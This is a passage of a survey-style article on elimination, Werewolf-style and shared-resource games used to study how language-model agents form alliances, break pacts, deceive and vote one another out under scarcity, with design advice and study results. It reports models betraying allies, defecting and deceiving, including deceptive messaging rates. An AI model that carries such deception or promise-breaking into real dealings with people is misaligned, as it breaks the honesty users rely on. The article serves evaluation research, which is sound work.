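# Elimination and social-deduction games as tests of how language-model agents form alliances and vote when resources are scarce

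## What these games are and what they can measure

In elimination and social-deduction games, such as the party game Werewolf and the television competition *Survivor*, players talk, bargain and then vote against one another, usually to remove someone from the game. Since 2023, researchers have replaced the human players with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers use the game logs to study how the models form alliances, whether they keep promises and whom they vote out. A few studies also give the group a resource, typically a fishery, that is too small to feed everyone.

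### One round of play

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) prints excerpts from a game among seven language models, each playing under a four-letter name. In every round, the players confer in pairs, speak to the whole group and vote one player out. When two remain, the eliminated players choose the winner as a jury.

In round 1, a player named ZJLW opened a private chat with XTFR and proposed an alliance. XTFR offered narrower terms, under which neither would vote for the other and both would vote against whoever gave the weakest speech. ZJLW accepted. By round 3, with five players left, XTFR had renewed that pact and held a similar one with PXBB. QSZX and FDDZ had kept their own pact since the start.

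The five players then made their speeches. QSZX, which had received three votes in the previous round, pointed out that PXBB and XTFR were using nearly identical phrases about what behaviour deserved a vote, and called this coordination. Each player then voted in private and gave a written reason. XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW voted for QSZX, which was eliminated with three of the five votes. FDDZ voted for ZJLW, writing that ZJLW held together the group threatening FDDZ's ally. QSZX voted for XTFR and wrote that it did not vote for PXBB because the two had agreed that round not to vote for each other. PXBB voted for QSZX despite the agreement and later won the game.

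Players who vote for the same target form a bloc, whether or not they declared an alliance. Blocs also form by chance. If five players each vote at random for one of the other four, three or more votes land on the same player in about a quarter of rounds (65 in 256), so the tally alone is weak evidence of coordination. Pacts and shared phrasing are stronger evidence.

### What an agent is

In this literature, an agent is a language model with a role, a memory of the game and a set of allowed actions. The model itself takes in and produces text, and it keeps nothing between calls. So at every turn the researcher's program has to supply the rules, the current state of the game and some record of the past, and then turn the reply into a legal move.

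*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) describes one such arrangement for a card game with secret roles. The rules go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede everything else. The rest of the prompt holds the public information, the player's earlier notes and a shortened history. The model must answer in a fixed format, with a free-text note to itself and one permitted action, such as playing a card. Other designs add steps between the model's choice of move and what the other players see. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of Werewolf, the model first writes its move as a short formal statement and then puts it into ordinary words. The other players see only the ordinary-language version, but the researchers keep both.

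All of this affects what a result means, because the behaviour comes from the whole system. An agent whose summary of the game omits a promise will break it without scheming. The public logs from the developer lechmazur's *Elimination Game Benchmark* contain errors of this sort, with players correcting others who were still plotting against someone already out of the game. Model size also matters. Olson and colleagues found that models below about 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) struggled to play at all, and sometimes announced that they were the traitor.

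### Three designs

In an open elimination game, players' identities are public, and everyone knows that everyone else wants to be the last one standing. The game is difficult because players need allies whom they must eventually beat. Agent Island and lechmazur's eight-player Elimination Game are both of this type.

In a hidden-role game, a secret minority plays against a majority that has to identify them. In the version of Werewolf just mentioned, two of the seven players are werewolves and know each other. Each night they choose a player to attack, while one villager, the seer, learns which side one other player is on. Each day everyone debates and votes on whom to execute. The village wins once both werewolves are gone, and the werewolves win once they equal or outnumber the surviving villagers. Mafia is the same game under another name. In Avalon, which is also popular with researchers,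 players argue over who should go on a series of missions that hidden traitors want to fail, and nobody is voted out.

The third design is the common-pool resource game, in which the group shares a stock that anyone can draw on and that shrinks with use. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a widely used simulation in which agents harvest from such a stock and then discuss what they have done. Without the discussion, they overused the stock by 22%.

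Agents talk to each other in nearly all of these studies. The elimination games and Werewolf add votes to expel players, and the resource games add material scarcity, but few studies have both. *The Energy Society* (2026) combines scarcity with messages. Each agent has a limited budget of tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write. Generating text uses up the budget, and the agent stops operating when it runs out. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) is a rare study that combines talk, expulsion by vote and scarcity. Five agents share a fishery, debate, and pass laws by majority vote. They write the laws as short computer programs, which can include removing a member.

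| Study | Talk | Scarce resource, apart from seats | How a player leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy | private and public | none | vote of the players |
| lechmazur | private and public | none | vote of the players |
| *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* | public debate | none | daytime vote or night attack |
| *Cooperate or Collapse* | group discussion | shared stock | no expulsion; the stock can collapse for everyone |
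| *The Energy Society* | recommendations between agents | tokens | exhausts its budget |
| Rehm | group discussion | shared fishery | law passed by majority, or poverty |

Every elimination game already contains scarcity, since seven players compete for one winning seat, but the rules fix the number of seats and nothing the players do can add one. A fishery regrows if the group leaves enough fish in it, so restraint, saving or sharing may keep everyone alive, and removing somebody is only one option. In Rehm's harshest setting, five agents need 35 units a round but the lake can sustain a catch of only 28, enough for exactly four. The group can expel someone, but it can also redistribute what its members have saved, or do nothing and let someone starve. In Agent Island, somebody has to leave every round, so a vote is evidence of whom the agents choose, but not of whether they would expel anyone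 if they had an alternative.

### Why researchers use games

Social skill is hard to score because most conversations have no correct outcome, so researchers usually have another language model grade the transcript. He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SOCIALGYM*, a collection of 22 games, object that such judges are costly and noisy, and that they are biased towards long answers and text like their own. In a game, the rules determine who won. The advantage is perhaps more one of cost and clarity than of accuracy. When He and colleagues ran a model judge on their games, it agreed with the actual result in 92.5% of comparisons between players.

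The advantage also has limits. The rules determine who won, but not whether a given sentence was a lie, so studies of deception often still use a model judge for that. In an elimination game, the program counts votes objectively, but the language models casting them may be biased. Murphy found that a juror was 8.3 percentage points more likely to back a finalist if the same company had made both models.

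Games also ease two other problems with fixed tests. The first is saturation, which happens when the best models answer every question correctly and the test can no longer distinguish them. In a game, the opponents improve as models do, and it is always possible for a new model to beat the current leader. Murphy concedes that games could still fail to separate the top models if those models stopped improving and merely traded wins. The second problem is contamination, which happens when a published test's questions and answers end up in the training data of later models. A game has no answer key to memorise, because the right move depends on what the other players do.

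However, Olson and colleagues point out that the internet is full of guides to Avalon and *Diplomacy*, a board game of negotiation and conquest, so a model may be repeating advice from its training data when it appears to be reasoning about its rivals. They invented a new game for this reason. The same problem presumably applies to games modelled on *Survivor*, and it will grow as researchers publish thousands of game logs.

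### From Werewolf to *Survivor*

This line of work starts with hidden-role games. In 2022 a team at Meta reached human-level play in *Diplomacy* by combining a language model with a separate planning system, and the following year researchers began to have general-purpose models play directly. By October 2023 *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation* (2023), a study of Avalon, cited several earlier papers on Avalon and Werewolf and criticised them for analysing the agents' behaviour only in part. These first benchmarks used a limited range of opponents. According to a comparison by He and colleagues, AvalonBench (2023) tested models against bots, and Werewolf Arena (2024) mostly matched models with others of the same family.

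Resource games first appeared in 2024 with GovSim. At the end of that year, *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) ordered the field's games from those about choosing to those about communicating.

Open elimination games came next. lechmazur's benchmark was in circulation by 12 April 2025, when the blog post *A Game of Bots* compared it to *Survivor* and suggested searching its logs for the most frightening messages. The benchmark's leaderboard covered 24 models. Murphy's 2026 study covers 49 models and 999 games. The study by He and colleagues uses two open elimination games and six hidden-role games, and every model faces opponents from other families. Rehm's voting fishery also dates from 2026, so work that combines all three elements is very recent.

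### Capability and propensity

According to QSZX, PXBB agreed not to vote for QSZX that round and then broke the agreement. It is unclear what we can learn from this about the model behind PXBB.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensities. A model has a capability if it would usually succeed at something when it tried. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and a model can have the capability without the propensity. An agent that breaks a promise while playing to win has shown that it can do so at a useful moment. The game log is much weaker evidence of whether it would do so unprompted, with no game to win. This evidence is weaker still in hidden-role games, where a werewolf that lies is playing the role the rules assigned it.

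A low score can also be misleading. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the case of a system that communicates well but may lose at persuasion because it has little tendency to manipulate. An observer who looks only at the score will conclude that it lacks skill.

LieCraft measures how often a model chooses to defect separately from how well it does when it defects. Before each mission, every player secretly decides whether to cooperate or become a "defector", who gains by sabotage. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to cooperate 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20%. When Claude did defect, it was the most successful defector of the twelve models. That result is tentative because it comes from few games, and Claude chose which ones to defect in. Nearly all its defections came in two of the ten storylines, a fantasy quest and a criminal gang. It always cooperated in the hospital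 and insurance versions, which have the same underlying mechanics.

That pattern fits Olson and colleagues' suspicion that models that recognise a game act like players and set ordinary norms aside. But some of their own results do not fit it. Gemma3-12B cooperated 92% of the time in the fantasy version and 31% of the time in the version about a financial crisis.

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue that capabilities and propensities are both dispositions, meaning stable facts about how behaviour would change as conditions change. On this view, researchers can't measure a propensity in a single setting. They have to propose which features of the situation matter, measure those features separately, and see how behaviour changes with them. In Rehm's study, five agents shared a lake that could not feed them all, and agents voted for laws that would remove them from it 34% of the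 time. A sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a sentence about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. A researcher who tested only one wording would have reported that the model was selfless or selfish depending on which wording they chose.

Whether a tendency is good or bad depends on the context. For example, punitiveness supports cooperation in some contexts and contributes to conflict in others, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*.

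### What a designer has to settle first

Researchers should decide which claim they want to test before they choose a game. A few clear logs may be enough to show that language models can use private talk to coordinate a vote, because that claim is only about what is possible. Showing that model A plays a game better than model B requires many games against a balanced set of opponents. Showing that model A tends to betray its partners requires more than either of these, including a real option to stay loyal, a chance rate of betrayal for comparison, and some variation in the instructions. A transcript of a single round could be cited for all three claims, but it would be decent evidence only for the first.

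A model's score in these games depends on the other players, so it can change when they do. Scores also go out of date quickly. He and colleagues tested ten models, ranging from GPT-5-mini down to one with 1.7 billion parameters. Even GPT-5.5, the leader in Murphy's results, is older than GPT-6 Astra, which *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) already discusses. Findings about small models' mistakes, in particular, may not apply well to the systems now in use.

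The last decision is which setting the claim should apply to. Luo and colleagues treat playing one game well and transferring that ability to another as separate achievements, each needing its own evidence. Transfer to settings outside games is a bigger step. Murphy calls Agent Island "low-stakes" because the models receive no explicit reward for winning, and warns that they could behave differently when more depends on the outcome. To make a claim about agents negotiating over a company's budget, a designer would do better to build that situation into the rules from the start than to argue afterwards that a vote on a fictional island resembles it.

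## Writing the rules for talk, votes and winning

The rules of an elimination game determine how many votes it takes to remove someone, who knows how the others voted, and whether a group of loyal allies can all win, so they account for some of the behaviour that researchers later attribute to the models. Agent Island is a good place to start because Murphy sets out its rules as an algorithm.

### Agent Island, step by step

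The program picks the seven models at random, never the same one twice, and the four-letter names keep players from knowing which models they are facing. Five elimination rounds follow, each with the same four phases:

1. Private conversations. The program puts the remaining players in a random order. Each in turn picks one other player, and the two exchange a fixed number of messages that nobody else sees. A popular player may have several conversations in a round, while an unpopular one has only the conversation it starts.
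2. Pitches. In a new random order, each player tells the whole group why it should stay.
3. The vote. Each player privately names one other player and gives a reason. The player with the most votes leaves, even with fewer than half of them (a plurality rule). If players tie for the most votes, the program picks one of them at random. It then tells everyone, including those already out, who has left.
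4. Memory. Every player, including those already out, updates its own record of the game.

Two players remain after the fifth round. Each makes a final pitch, and the five eliminated players vote privately for the winner. Murphy's ratings depend only on who wins, so finishing second is worth no more than being eliminated first.

XTFR's round 1 offer to ZJLW, "we agree not to vote each other", was private, so no other player saw it. But the behaviour QSZX denounced in round 3 as "coordination pretending to be principle" was already partly public. PXBB had just told the group that it and XTFR had agreed on what to penalise, while denying that its no-vote pacts amounted to a voting bloc. According to their closing speeches, however, PXBB and XTFR voted for the same player in each of the last four rounds. Two players voting at random would do this about once in 600 tries, though two players who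 react in the same way to the same speeches could also do it without any agreement.

### Three other rule sets

The Elimination Game has eight players, labelled P1 to P8. According to lechmazur's repository, each round opens with one public statement per player, of up to 80 words. The players then rank one another as partners for private talk, and pairs hold three short exchanges, with limits of 70, 50 and 30 words. A secret vote follows, and the player with the most votes leaves. If the vote is tied, the game holds further statements and a second vote. If the players are still tied, the program compares the total votes each has received so far, and if those are also equal, it picks at random. When two players remain, the six eliminated players vote one finalist out, and the other wins. Unlike Agent Island, the benchmark gives partial points for every finishing place.

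He and colleagues include two elimination games in SOCIALGYM. Both start with six players and eliminate players until three are left. In their version of Survivor, the three eliminated players form a jury and choose among the three finalists. The paper describes the eliminations and the jury vote only as following the format of the US television show, so anyone who needs the exact tie rule has to look in the published code.

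Dead Last has no jury. A player leaves only if more than half of the votes are for that player. The last three players each propose a split of 100 points, and they receive the points only if all three proposals are identical. When they could talk first, they agreed on a split 40% of the time. The commercial game that He and colleagues adapted ends instead in a showdown between two players.

| | Agent Island | Elimination Game | Survivor | Dead Last |
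|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Votes to remove someone | the most | the most | as on the television show | more than half |
| If the vote is tied | random draw | new vote, then total votes so far, then random draw | as on the television show | nobody leaves |
| Players left at the end | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Who decides the result | 5 jurors | 6 jurors | 3 jurors | the survivors, unanimously |

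### How far a bloc of four can get

Suppose four of the seven players in Agent Island agree to protect one another and vote together. They have a majority, so they can vote out the three outsiders in three rounds, even if the outsiders also vote together. The rules then require two more eliminations, so the allies must vote out two of their own.

| Players left | Who has to leave | Votes the bloc controls | Jury after the vote |
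|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | an outsider | 4 of 7 | 1 outsider |
| 6 | an outsider | 4 of 6 | 2 outsiders |
| 5 | an outsider | 4 of 5 | 3 outsiders |
| 4 | a bloc member | all, but the bloc must split | 3 outsiders, 1 former ally |
| 3 | a bloc member | all, but the bloc must split | 3 outsiders, 2 former allies |

The outsiders now hold three of the five jury votes, so they can choose the winner if they agree. Because both finalists helped to remove all three of them, the outsiders have to decide on other grounds, such as which finalist misled them less or makes the better final speech. A member of the bloc that plans ahead should therefore care what the outsiders think of it, even while voting them out.

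A larger bloc still faces jurors with a grievance, but more of them are its former allies. A bloc of five removes two outsiders and then three of its own members, who form the majority of the jury. A bloc of three leaves four outsiders on the jury and has to break up one round before the end.

Some of these betrayals are unavoidable. Every player must vote, and nobody can vote for itself, so when three players are left, anyone who has promised not to vote for either of the others has to break a promise. XTFR seems to have been in this position. It had renewed no-vote pacts with ZJLW and PXBB in round 3, and by round 5 they were its only opponents. It voted for ZJLW and told the jury that this was "rule-first, not loyalty-first". If both pacts were still in force, this vote would be counted as a betrayal in a simple tally of broken promises, although XTFR could not have kept both.

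If a player loses the three-way vote outright, both of the others must have voted against that player, so both finalists have voted out the last juror to join. The finalists can still differ in what they had promised. XTFR had made a pact with ZJLW in the first round, and PXBB went on to win. That fits the idea that juries punish broken promises, but one game is very little evidence.

### What a bloc needs under other voting rules

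Under plurality voting, a bloc much smaller than a majority can decide the vote if everyone else is disorganised. Suppose three of the seven players vote to eliminate the same outsider and the other four each vote at random. The bloc eliminates its target 35 times out of 36. If the other four vote together against a member of the bloc, they always win. A small bloc therefore relies on the others failing to coordinate, and their ability to coordinate depends largely on the rules for talking.

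A strict-majority rule removes this advantage. Three votes out of seven are not enough, so the bloc has to recruit a fourth player. The rule also makes it easier for one member to sabotage the bloc. If one member of a bloc of four quietly votes for somebody else, the other three will probably still remove their target under plurality, but the vote fails under a strict majority. With four players left, two votes can be enough under plurality, but a strict majority needs three, so everyone except the target has to agree.

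Under a strict-majority rule, the game stalls when no player receives more than half of the votes, so the designer needs to limit the number of attempts. If the rule requires votes from more than half of the living players, an abstention also has the same effect as a vote to keep the target. When He and colleagues' program can't read a model's reply, it takes no action for that model, which in a vote is an abstention. This could distort comparisons between models, because weak models produce more of these replies. Across all of SOCIALGYM's games, the program could not use 0.6% of GPT-5-mini's replies as written, compared with 11.1% of the smallest model's, although a card-trading game accounts for most of these errors.

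The tie rule apparently decided who left in round 2 of the published Agent Island game. Six players voted, and HQKM was eliminated. QSZX, which stayed, later mentioned that it had received three votes. If so, HQKM must have received the other three, and a random draw saved QSZX. In the next round, QSZX accused PXBB and XTFR of coordination, so the rest of the game depended on that draw.

The other rule sets would have treated the same ballots differently. In the Elimination Game, the group would have heard more speeches and voted again, which gives a bloc time to win over one more player. If the second vote had also been tied, earlier votes would have counted, so QSZX's unsuccessful round 1 vote against HQKM could have helped to remove HQKM in round 2. This rule gives players a reason to avoid making enemies early and blocs a reason to build up votes against a future target. In Dead Last,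 three votes out of six would have removed nobody.

### What betrayal costs

In a game with a jury, a player who betrays an ally may later need that ally's vote. If there are two finalists and five jurors who each vote by coin toss, each finalist wins half the time. If one juror is instead certain to vote against one finalist, that finalist's chance of winning drops to 31%, because it needs three of the other four votes. With two such jurors, the chance drops to 12.5%. The effect is smaller if the jurors blame both finalists.

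Jurors can punish finalists only for conduct they know about. In Agent Island, eliminated players learn who leaves in each later round and hear the final pitches, but they take no part in later private conversations. A juror who left in round 1 may therefore rely heavily on the finalists' own accounts. PXBB and XTFR each recited their complete voting record to the jury. Because votes are secret, a finalist could presumably lie about their record, although jurors who had compared notes with allies might notice.

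Without a jury, the last two players would vote to eliminate each other, so the game needs another ending. If a coin toss decides the winner, each finalist has a 50% chance however it reached the final. Eliminated players have no say in the result, so betraying someone who is then eliminated hurts the betrayer only if the remaining players notice and stop trusting it. If the last two players share the prize instead, a pair can stay loyal to each other for the whole game.

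However, a jury also gives players a reason to betray their allies, because a well-liked ally is hard to beat in the final. In the logs that lechmazur published, DeepSeek R1 urged a partner to act because "P2's jury appeal outweighs ours". Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke with its closest ally on the grounds that the ally would be too strong to face at the end. So a jury could raise or lower the overall rate of betrayal. Agent Island can't show which, because Murphy ran every game under the same rules.

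The number of finalists probably matters as much as the jury. In Survivor, three allies can reach the final together without breaking a promise. They start with only half of the votes, so a united opposition could tie with them, but after one successful elimination they have three votes out of five. In Dead Last, they need an outsider's help once, because the first elimination takes four votes out of six. After that, their own three votes are enough. They then score points only if all three agree, so an ally who feels cheated can veto the deal and leave the other two with nothing. Agent Island has only two finalists, so a trio has to break up. A higher betrayal rate in Agent Island than in Survivor would therefore be weak evidence about the models.

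### How the rules shape the evidence

A designer also has to consider what researchers will be able to learn from the logs. Murphy did not vary ballot secrecy, memory or names, so most of what follows is reasoning about their likely effects.

Private channels let researchers compare what a player tells its ally with what it tells the group, and see whom it approaches and when. But private talk also gives players unequal information, so a player may vote badly simply because nobody spoke to it. Players may also repeat what they hear in private. In lechmazur's logs, several players complain that a partner has passed on their conversation, in some cases word for word. lechmazur also ran a version with only public statements, which helps show whether a model's rank depends on private bargaining. In Survivor, He and colleagues found that removing all discussion made votes more scattered.

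The order of speaking affects what a player can say. QSZX could point out the matching phrases only because it spoke after both PXBB and XTFR. Order also makes coordination harder to identify, since a later speaker may just be copying an earlier one. Agent Island draws a new order for each phase, so the advantages of position even out over many games, though not within a single game. He and colleagues shuffled the seats, then rated the models separately in early and late seats. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.93, which suggests that seat order had little effect on rankings across their games, but it could still affect a particular accusation or vote.

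With secret ballots, players can lie about their own votes or be wrong about other people's, and the researcher can check. In round 3 of the Agent Island game, for example, FDDZ voted for ZJLW, claiming that ZJLW, XTFR and PXBB had cast the three votes against QSZX in the previous round. If the players reported the tally and their own votes correctly, that round was a tie with three votes each against QSZX and HQKM, and PXBB and XTFR voted for QSZX. HQKM could not vote for itself, so the three votes against it must have come from QSZX, ZJLW and FDDZ. In that case, FDDZ tried to remove ZJLW partly for a vote that ZJLW had not cast, even though both of them had voted for HQKM.

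Public ballots would have prevented that mistake. They would also have shown everyone who kept their promises, which probably makes betrayal riskier and therefore rarer. A low betrayal rate under public ballots might then reflect fear of retaliation. If players also vote one after another, later voters can follow the majority, and a bloc may appear even though nobody agreed to vote together.

An intermediate option is to keep the ballots secret but announce the totals. If four allies agree on a target who then receives only three votes, they know that one of them has defected but not which one. Murphy's algorithm announces only the name of the player who leaves, yet QSZX and FDDZ both refer to three votes. The program may also have displayed the totals, or the players may have worked them out from conversation. Players in the Elimination Game also quote running totals of the votes against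 them. Whether an agent has seen the totals affects how to interpret its suspicion of an ally, which may be sound reasoning if it has and a guess if it hasn't.

Memory rules affect whether an apparent betrayal is deliberate. In Agent Island, each player updates its own memory after every round. The Elimination Game gives players the public history and their own private conversations, and some models in some games could also take notes. A full history gives an agent less reason to forget a deal, but it gets long, and the model may overlook parts of it. Summaries are shorter but may drop the terms of a deal. FDDZ, for example, was unsure in round 3 whether its agreement with PXBB still applied. Researchers who save what each agent could see when it voted can at least distinguish a forgotten promise from one the agent remembered and broke.

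Anonymous names prevent players from reacting to a famous brand, but they do not hide a model's writing style, which may be one reason jurors still favoured finalists from their own provider. Numbered labels such as P2 and P6 are also easy to mix up, and in one of lechmazur's logs a player introduced itself under another player's label. SOCIALGYM's prompts use ordinary first names, such as Stephen, which are harder to confuse. Models may associate these names with a gender or a nationality, so the program should assign them to models at random.

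Finally, the prize determines what counts as playing well. If only the winner gets anything, an agent that expects to lose has no reason to keep its promises or to prefer second place to last. A single winner also gives noisy data. When He and colleagues played the same Survivor line-ups twice, the winner changed in 73% of cases, compared with the 83% expected if the winner were drawn at random from six players. Awarding points for every finishing place uses more of the information in each game, but it also rewards a different skill, because a harmless player whom stronger allies keep in the game until the final can score well without persuading a jury.

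A shared prize may not make agents more honest. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed agents running on GPT-5.4 in a resource-gathering simulation and never mentioned deception or strategy in the prompts. They classed 28.65% of messages as deceptive when the agents' goals were fully aligned, compared with 21.65% when the goals were competitive. The simulation isn't an elimination game, and the result depends on what counts as deception, so it may not carry over to a vote, but it is a good reason to test the effect of a shared prize rather than assume it.

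A scoring method can also treat a shared prize as a win for one player. In Dead Last, three finalists may agree to split the points 40, 30 and 30, and all three do better than they would without a deal. But He and colleagues' ratings compare players in pairs, so the finalist with 40 points counts as having beaten the other two. An agent playing for points might reasonably propose a different split from one playing for rank.

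### Rules to fix and publish

Someone else should be able to run the same game from the published description. It should state:

- how many players start, how the program assigns models to seats, and what names the players see;
- who can talk privately, how they find partners, how long messages can be, and who speaks first;
- how many votes remove a player, and whether the threshold counts living players or valid ballots;
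- whether players may abstain, and what happens to a ballot that the program can't read;
- every step of the tie-break, for the jury as well as for eliminations;
- what players learn after a vote: the name of the loser, the totals, or every ballot;
- what each agent remembers, who writes any summaries, and what eliminated players can still see;
- how many finalists there are, who chooses among them, and when a deadlocked game stops;
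- what the prompt tells agents about the prize, and how the ratings treat every place below first.

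## Adding a resource that cannot support everyone

When players share a resource, the rules can make expulsion optional, and hunger gives the group a reason to consider it. The resource feeds players during the game, whereas the survivors in Dead Last divide the prize after voting ends. A designer can therefore calculate how many agents the resource could not support and compare that number with how many the group expelled.

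### How many agents a yield supports

The yield is the amount a group can take every round without shrinking the stock. The number of agents it supports is the yield divided by what each agent needs per round, rounded down.

Suppose seven agents share a resource that yields 40 units a round, and the survivors always split the yield equally. Each agent needs 8 units a round to stay alive, so the resource can support only five of them.

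| Agents expelled | Units for each remaining agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 | nobody has enough |
| 1 | 6.7 | nobody has enough |
| 2 | 8 | everyone left has exactly enough |
| 3 | 10 | everyone left has 2 units to spare |

Four of the seven agents form a bloc, which gives them a strict majority, and they expel all three outsiders. Only two expulsions are necessary. The third saves nobody, but it gives each of the four members 2 more units by splitting the 8 units that the fifth agent would have eaten. The number of expulsions made minus the number needed therefore distinguishes expulsion for gain from expulsion out of necessity. If the difference is negative, the group has expelled too few agents and somebody will starve.

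A positive gap may reflect greed, but the bloc may also have miscalculated how many members the resource supports or wanted a margin of safety. Researchers can check for miscalculation by asking each agent for that number outside the game. They can remove the need for a margin by keeping the yield constant and telling the agents it won't change.

A starting reserve also changes the calculation. If the game lasts a known number of rounds, the designer can divide the reserve by that number and add the result to the yield. The seven agents in the example need 56 units a round, which is 16 more than the yield, so a reserve of 160 units would support them all through a ten-round game without any expulsions.

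### What the designer has to set

The stock needs a starting size and a rule for regrowth. In GovSim, the simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse*, the lake starts at its maximum of 100 units. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that maximum, but if the stock falls below 5 it collapses permanently. A group can therefore take 50 units from a full lake every month. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses a slower and more realistic rule, under which a stock *R* with maximum *K* and growth rate *r* grows by *rR*(1 − *R*/*K*) each round. Growth is fastest when the stock is at half its maximum, so the largest sustainable yield is *rK*/4 per round. Other designs have no stock, only a capacity that is the same every round, so overuse in one round does not reduce what is available in the next.

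Whether agents can starve depends on how much each one needs. GovSim sets no minimum, so its agents can be greedy or cautious but cannot starve. In Rehm's version, each agent needs 7 units a round. Any shortfall comes out of the agent's savings, and an agent that can't cover it leaves the game permanently. Gupta and colleagues' prompt sets a daily need for each villager and includes the warning, "When your payoff becomes negative, you die."

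Designs differ in whether agents can see the stock and one another's catches. In GovSim, agents choose their catches privately and simultaneously, and the program then announces each catch. Gupta and colleagues show their agents the stock but don't explain how a catch turns into a payoff, so the agents have to infer it. If only some agents can see the stock, they can exaggerate a shortage to justify an expulsion, and the others can't check. That might suit a study of deception, but a study of necessity should show everyone the stock, the yield and the need.

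The rules must also specify whether agents can transfer what they have. In Rehm's fishery, a law can move savings between members or through a common treasury, but it can't create or destroy units. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent a formal right to seize everything left in the pool.

Transfers let a threatened agent give up resources in exchange for protection. In the constructed example, the fifth agent would have to give the bloc 8 units a round to match what the bloc's members gain by expelling it. That is its whole ration, so it would need savings to make the transfer. If agents start with unequal wealth, the others may vote out the poorest one for reasons that have little to do with trust or persuasion.

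Finally, the designer has to decide what happens to an expelled member's share. In the example it returns to the pool, so every expulsion leaves more for each remaining agent. If the share is removed from the game instead, the others gain no food by expelling someone. If the voters inherit the expelled agent's savings, they have a reason to expel a rich agent even when food is plentiful.

### GovSim, where restraint is enough

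GovSim's fishing lake can support all five agents indefinitely if each takes no more than 10 units a month, so they have to show restraint, but nobody has to leave. The game lasts up to 12 months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic, one with a pasture and the other with a river that factories pollute.

In 2024 even this was too hard for most models. The best of the fifteen, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full year in 53.3% of its runs (eight of fifteen). Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7%, and many of the smaller models exhausted the resource in the first month. The 22% rise in overuse without discussion comes from the four models that had survived in more than a tenth of their runs, so it reflects how discussion helped the stronger models of the time. In most of their conversations, these models agreed on catch limits at or below the sustainable level.

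The agents probably failed in large part because they reasoned poorly. When the researchers asked models in isolation how much to take, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Survival increased by an average of four months when the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory stating the most each agent could catch without shrinking the stock if everyone did the same. If a designer adds expulsion to such a game, some votes will probably reflect the same mistakes.

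The study also gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into a routine before adding a fifth, which was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. Survival fell from 53.3% to 33.3% of runs, and the agents' shares became much less equal. In one successful run, the group persuaded the newcomer to catch less. The group had no way to expel it, so the experiment can't show whether agents who could vote it out would have tried persuasion first.

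Newer models do better, although the comparison is loose. Rehm ran eight of them in a version with no lawmaking and an ample lake, and the lake lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs. That version uses only the fishery, adds the need for 7 units a round, and has just five runs per model. The differences between models were large:

| Model | Runs in which the lake lasted | Average number of agents alive at the end |
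|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 of 5 | 5.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 of 5 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 |

GPT-5.4 Mini's groups used 70% of the sustainable catch and shared it perfectly equally, as would happen if every agent took exactly 7 units every round. Mistral Large 3 never overfished, yet most of its agents starved even though the lake could have fed them. GovSim's original survival rate would count those runs as complete successes. Once agents have needs, a study has to report how many agents survived as well as whether the resource lasted.

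Variants of GovSim often change more than one thing. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes the discussion phase but also removes the hint about what would happen if everyone took the same amount, so comparing it with the original would not isolate the effect of discussion. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs the game with three agents and with five. On GovSim's standard lake, three agents could take 16 units each and five could take only 10, so reducing the group size also increases each agent's share.

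### Norms and punishment in rich and poor lakes

Gupta and colleagues compare a harsh lake, which has a growth rate of 0.2, with a rich one, which has a rate of 0.6. By the formula above, the largest sustainable yield is 5% of the lake's capacity in the harsh version and 15% in the rich one. This threefold difference is a strong test of scarcity, but the harsh lake doesn't necessarily force anyone to die, because that depends on the ratio of yield to need.

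Agents in this study choose how hard to fish, and can give up some of their own resources to punish another agent. They also see how well others are doing and can imitate them. At the end of each round, they propose rules for the community and vote on which to adopt. The vote doesn't remove anyone, though agents can starve. Short instructions, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", make each group altruistic, selfish or mixed at the start.

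In the harsh lake, altruistic groups of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) survived longer than selfish ones. Smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting attitude. Across all seven models, the starting attitude had no clear effect on survival (p = 0.106), although its effect differed between models. In the rich lake, altruism could be harmful, because some altruistic groups of smaller models took too little and starved, as Mistral Large 3's agents did in Rehm's fishery.

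Gupta and colleagues then tested three of the models with parts of the design removed. Groups with neither voting nor imitation lasted 16.2 rounds on average, and groups with imitation alone lasted 17.6. Groups that could vote but not imitate lasted 27.1 rounds, or 38.2 if they started out selfish. Imitation may have hurt selfish groups because the most successful agent in the short run is often the one overfishing. The benefit of voting alone depended on the model. GPT-4o's groups lasted only 16.7 rounds, while the other two models' groups averaged 32.3.

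The evidence on punishment is weaker for this topic because it comes from a test whose agents followed simple numerical rules and were not language models. In that test, cooperation collapsed faster when the researchers switched punishment off after 15 rounds. The test checks that the simulated world behaves like human experiments, but it can't show how a language model would use a power to punish or expel.

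### A fixed capacity

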